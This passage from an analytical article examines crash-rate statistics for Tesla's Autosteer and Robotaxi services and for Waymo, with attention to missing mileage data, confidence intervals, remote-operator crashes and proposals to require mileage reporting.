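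Randy Whitfield, a statistician at Quality Control Systems Corp., requested the underlying data under FOIA and sued when NHTSA refused. In September 2018 a federal judge found NHTSA's arguments for secrecy unpersuasive, and Whitfield got the records. Salon's *Dubious record for highway safety agency in public information lawsuits* found that NHTSA had won none of the 12 FOIA suits brought against it since 2007, although three were still pending. Compared with that record, the agency's partial victory over the Post was unusual.

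Whitfield reported in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* that many cars had no exact mileage for the date when Tesla installed Autosteer, and that NHTSA had left out miles it could not assign to the period before or after. He also found that most of the omitted miles belonged to cars with little recorded driving before installation, so leaving them out made the crash rate before installation look too high.

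For example, suppose a group of cars had ten crashes in 10 million miles before the update, or one per million. If the data included all ten crashes but only 5 million of those miles, the rate would appear to be two per million. An unchanged rate of one per million after the update would then look like a 50% improvement.

Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars NHTSA studied, or 13%, had complete mileage for both periods. Among them, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 air bag deployments per million miles. Such a small share of the fleet may not have been typical, so the increase doesn't show that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. But it left NHTSA's claim of a 40% improvement without support, about two years after the agency had made it. NHTSA did not answer when Salon's reporter asked about the case.

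## Tesla's Robotaxi crashes and the missing mileage

Missing mileage undermined NHTSA's Autosteer claim, and it has also made Tesla's Robotaxi service hard to judge. Tesla opened the service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a safety monitor. Tesla reports the cars as ADS vehicles, so the public files include minor scrapes that the maker of a Level 2 car would not have to report. Until May 2026, Tesla withheld every crash narrative, and the only mileage figures available were totals that Tesla occasionally gave investors.

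### One crash per 57,000 miles

Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gave the crash count that most later estimates used. Gioino's *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (2026) turned that count into a rate, starting from about 700,000 paid miles through November 2025 and using an estimate of 800,000 by mid-January. Fourteen crashes over 800,000 miles is one per 57,000. According to Tesla's safety report, human drivers have a minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the Robotaxis appeared to crash four times as often.

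With only 14 crashes, chance alone could change this estimate substantially. If crashes happen independently at a steady underlying rate, their number over a fixed distance follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is then 7.7 to 23.5 crashes. Over 800,000 miles, that is between one crash per 105,000 miles and one per 34,000.

Even the best case is well short of the 229,000 miles per collision that Tesla reports for human drivers. At that rate, human drivers would average 3.5 collisions over the distance the Robotaxis drove, and they would have 14 or more only about once in 50,000 tries. Bad luck therefore can't explain the gap, but the Robotaxi and human figures may not measure the same thing.

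One problem is that Gioino's starting mileage figure covers paid miles, which may leave out trips between customers. Of the 17 crash narratives that Tesla later released, at least nine describe a car with no passenger. If a third of the fleet's driving was unpaid and missing from the total, the fleet drove 1.2 million miles and had one crash per 86,000 miles.

None of the crash narratives mentions a highway, while an average for human drivers normally includes highway miles, which tend to produce fewer collisions. This makes the Robotaxis look worse than they should. The safety monitors have the opposite effect because they could prevent some crashes. The crash rate therefore measures the software and a human together.

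The largest problem is probably the definition of a crash. The order requires Tesla to report a tyre touching a kerb at 2 miles an hour if the damage meets the reporting threshold. A person who did the same while parking would probably not appear in any statistics. Tesla collects its own collision data automatically from its cars, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, and a car may not register a mirror brushing a truck.

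It is unclear whose driving the human figure describes. Gioino attributes it to the average American Tesla driver, while TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* attributes it to human drivers in North America generally.

Gioino also gives a harsher comparison, in which the Robotaxis crash eight times as often as people, who average one crash per 500,000 miles. But the 500,000-mile figure covers only crashes reported to the police, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). If 22% of the Robotaxi crashes were serious enough to report, as in the insurers' study of Level 4 vehicles, about three of the 14 would be comparable, or one per 260,000 miles. Three crashes are too few to show whether the Robotaxis crash more or less often than people.

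Counts for single months are even less informative. Tesla filed five reports in one monthly batch and one in the next. Electrek pointed out that the lower count was little evidence of improvement without the miles driven, and that an ice storm had shut the service down for several days in January.

### What the 17 narratives showed

In May 2026, Tesla filed new versions of its older ADS reports without the confidentiality claims. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, reproduced all 17 narratives in condensed form. They fall into these groups:

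| What happened | Crashes | Tesla's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit a stopped Tesla | 6 | 0 |
| Another vehicle hit a moving Tesla | 2 | 2 and 6 |
| The Tesla hit an object while driving itself | 6 | 1 to 18 |
| The Tesla hit an object while a teleoperator drove it | 2 | 8 and 9 |
| A dog ran into the Tesla's path | 1 | 27 |

The vehicles that hit the six stopped cars were a car, a pickup truck, an SUV, a city bus, a motor scooter and a pedicab. While the software was driving, Robotaxis hit a metal chain across a car park entrance, a trailer hitch sticking out into a street, a wooden electrical pole, a parked tow truck and two kerbs. No narrative describes a serious injury. Tesla reported hospitalisation in only one crash, in which an SUV hit the back of a Robotaxi that was creeping forward at a yield sign. The safety monitor later sought a medical evaluation.

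The narratives corrected some earlier impressions. Gioino had said the Tesla ran into an SUV in the yield-sign crash, and had called a 17 mph collision with a fixed object "perhaps most damning". According to Tesla, uneven pavement had punctured a tyre in the latter crash, and the tyre then touched a kerb as the car pulled over. Reporters could not have known this from the public columns, so Tesla's secrecy made its own record look worse. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reached a similar conclusion, although it found the collisions with small obstacles and the teleoperator crashes concerning.

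Tesla does not appear to have explained why it dropped the claims, and the Washington Post ruling had not required it to. Tesla's Level 2 narratives were still redacted when Hill and Parkinson reviewed three fatal crashes in November.

Removing the crashes that other people caused seems to close the gap between Robotaxis and Tesla's figure for human drivers. Another road user hit the Tesla in six of the first 14 crashes. The other eight give a rate of one crash per 100,000 miles, with a 95% range of about 51,000 to 232,000 miles per crash, which just reaches the human figure.

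But the human figure includes people whose cars were hit while they waited at red lights. If half of all human collisions were of this kind, removing them would change the human figure from one per 229,000 miles to one per 458,000, and the Robotaxis would again appear to crash more than four times as often. The real share may differ, but a fair comparison has to exclude the same kinds of crashes from both figures. How a car drives can also affect how often it is hit, because a robotaxi that hesitates or brakes unexpectedly may get hit from behind more often.

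These are also Tesla's own accounts, and they sometimes conflict with the rest of the form. In a later report on a June 2026 crash in Austin, Tesla wrote in the narrative that the Model Y stopped before an SUV reversed into it, but another field lists the Model Y's movement as "Backing".

### Crashes under remote operators

Tesla has told lawmakers that remote operators may drive its Robotaxis, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In July 2025, a safety monitor asked for help because a car would not move forward. A teleoperator took control, turned left, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and a teleoperator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

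The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026. A Model Y had stopped on a dead-end road and needed help to leave. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* quotes Tesla's narrative, in which the car went onto a grassy slope and the remote operator hit "a hidden tree stump" while trying to recover the car. The car was moving at 2 miles an hour and nobody was hurt. For the first time, Tesla listed the operator type as a remote driver.

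By the end of September, Motorhead had counted five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. In four of them, according to the narratives, the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took over. Tesla marked the ADS as "verified engaged" in all five, and in two it did not enter a remote operator. Without the narratives, a reader would have blamed the software for crashes in which a person was driving. The software still needed help in at least four of them, so the crashes count against the service even if they reveal little about how well the software steers.

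A remote takeover that goes well never produces a crash report, so every takeover in the reports would end in a collision however safe remote driving was. Electrek nonetheless stresses that every one did, and *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) repeats the point. Five crashes would be alarming in 50 takeovers but not in 50,000, and Tesla does not disclose how many takeovers there are.

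Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that its remote staff advise the software rather than drive the car, and that the software can reject their guidance. The one exception is a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stuck vehicle at 2 miles an hour. Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training. Motorhead found no case of remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

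### The newest Robotaxi reports

Tesla began removing safety monitors in January 2026. Motorhead's count through September is 43 crashes, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without.

Many of the newer crashes resemble the earlier ones. In May, a Robotaxi in Dallas turned into a car park entrance at 5 miles an hour and hit a thin metal chain, eight months after a car in Austin had done the same at 6. NHTSA designed the order to produce leads like this, because a repeated crash is stronger evidence of a software flaw than a single one. In the two crashes that Tesla reported for mid-June to mid-July, its cars were stationary and human drivers were responsible, according to EVwire.

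At least one recent injury report is based on a customer's allegation. In September, a Model Y with two riders drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 miles an hour. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists the crash as a minor injury with hospitalisation. In its summary, Tesla says only that one customer "alleged they sought medical care".

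The files now also include the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi. Loynds reports eight Cybercab crashes. Four involved driverless cars in Austin, and four involved cars with human supervisors in Austin, Lehi, Philadelphia and Tampa. The ADS file correctly includes crashes of supervised test cars, but a mileage total for driverless service should leave out the miles those cars drove. Dividing all the crashes in the file by that total would therefore exaggerate the crash rate.

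Driverless mileage is now easier to find. On a July earnings call, Tesla's head of AI software claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported that the total had reached 1 million by early September. By late October, Tesla was publishing a weekly safety report with driverless mileage.

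Motorhead puts the driverless total through September at nearly 2 million miles, which means about one crash per 83,000 miles. The 95% range is roughly 56,000 to 130,000 miles per crash and overlaps heavily with the range for the first 14 crashes. The figures therefore don't show whether the service became safer or more dangerous after the monitors left.

Tesla's driverless crashes rose from three a month from May to July to nine in August and six in September. Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than miles, but Tesla's announced totals suggest that the monthly count rose because the cars drove much more. Through July, the fleet had nine driverless crashes in somewhat more than 380,000 miles, or roughly one per 45,000. In August and September, it had 15 in about 1.5 million miles, or one per 100,000. These are rough figures based on small counts, and later reports could add crashes.

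On 2 December, Tesla announced that its Robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Dividing that by 43 crashes gives one crash per 233,000 miles, almost exactly Tesla's figure for human drivers. This rate is misleading because the crash count ends in September, while the mileage runs to December. Kothari also points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it is unclear whether the total includes supervised rides or testing.

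### Waymo's mileage and its comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage every quarter, about three months late, and does not redact its crash narratives. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). The delay can also distort comparisons. In October, Elon Musk declared victory over Waymo in Austin in response to a chart that compared Tesla's best week, 438,000 miles, with Waymo's weekly average of 406,000 miles for April to June.

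The mileage lets Waymo compare its crash rates with those of human drivers. Waymo (2026) covers more than 220 million miles through March and reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas over the same period. Crashes with any reported injury and crashes in which an air bag deployed were each 82% less frequent.

Waymo counts these crashes regardless of fault, so both its figure and the human figure include crashes that someone else caused. Injuries and air bag deployments are also much easier to define consistently than minor contacts. This design avoids the two main weaknesses of the early Tesla estimates.

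Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed version in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin and divided crashes into 11 types. The human crash rates came from crash records for those areas, adjusted to reflect where Waymo's cars drove. They found that, compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

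David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Equivalent trips are hard to identify, since matching the area does not guarantee the same streets, weather or time of day. Waymo also chose the methods and did the analysis itself.

These objections leave room for error, but only a large error could fully account for a reduction of around 80% in injury crashes. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The US averages somewhat more than one road death per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles would be expected to produce only about three.

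### Proposals to require mileage

On 16 June 2026, Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to make companies report miles travelled, the number of vehicles deployed, road types and operating conditions (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They also asked for the data and methods behind any public safety claim, and for reporting to cover traffic violations, sudden stops and interference with emergency vehicles as well as crashes.

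The senators' main example is Tesla's promotion of FSD. They say Tesla compared its own crashes involving air bag deployments with federal data on crashes by human drivers that required a tow, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. Federal data on air bag deployments were available. Mileage alone would not have prevented this mismatch, so the request for methods is as important as the one for mileage.

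NHTSA had already declined to collect fleet mileage when it renewed the order in May, which is reasonable if the order serves only to find defects. The senators reply that companies promote their vehicles with safety statistics that the regulator lacks the data to check.

Companies may also object that rivals and journalists would misuse the figures, as Tesla argued about its software versions in the Post's lawsuit. The early Robotaxi estimates partly support that concern, but much of the trouble with those estimates came from too little information. Tesla and Waymo now both publish driverless mileage, so it is hard to argue that a basic mileage total is too sensitive to disclose.

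A requirement to report mileage would be harder to meet for Level 2 systems than for robotaxis, because some carmakers receive little data from privately owned cars, while robotaxi operators already track their fleets. For robotaxis, the useful figures would be monthly miles in each city, separated by whether a safety monitor was on board and whether a passenger was. When reporting is voluntary, each company decides which miles to count and when to publish them. NHTSA could define which miles count in the permanent crash-reporting rule it plans to propose.
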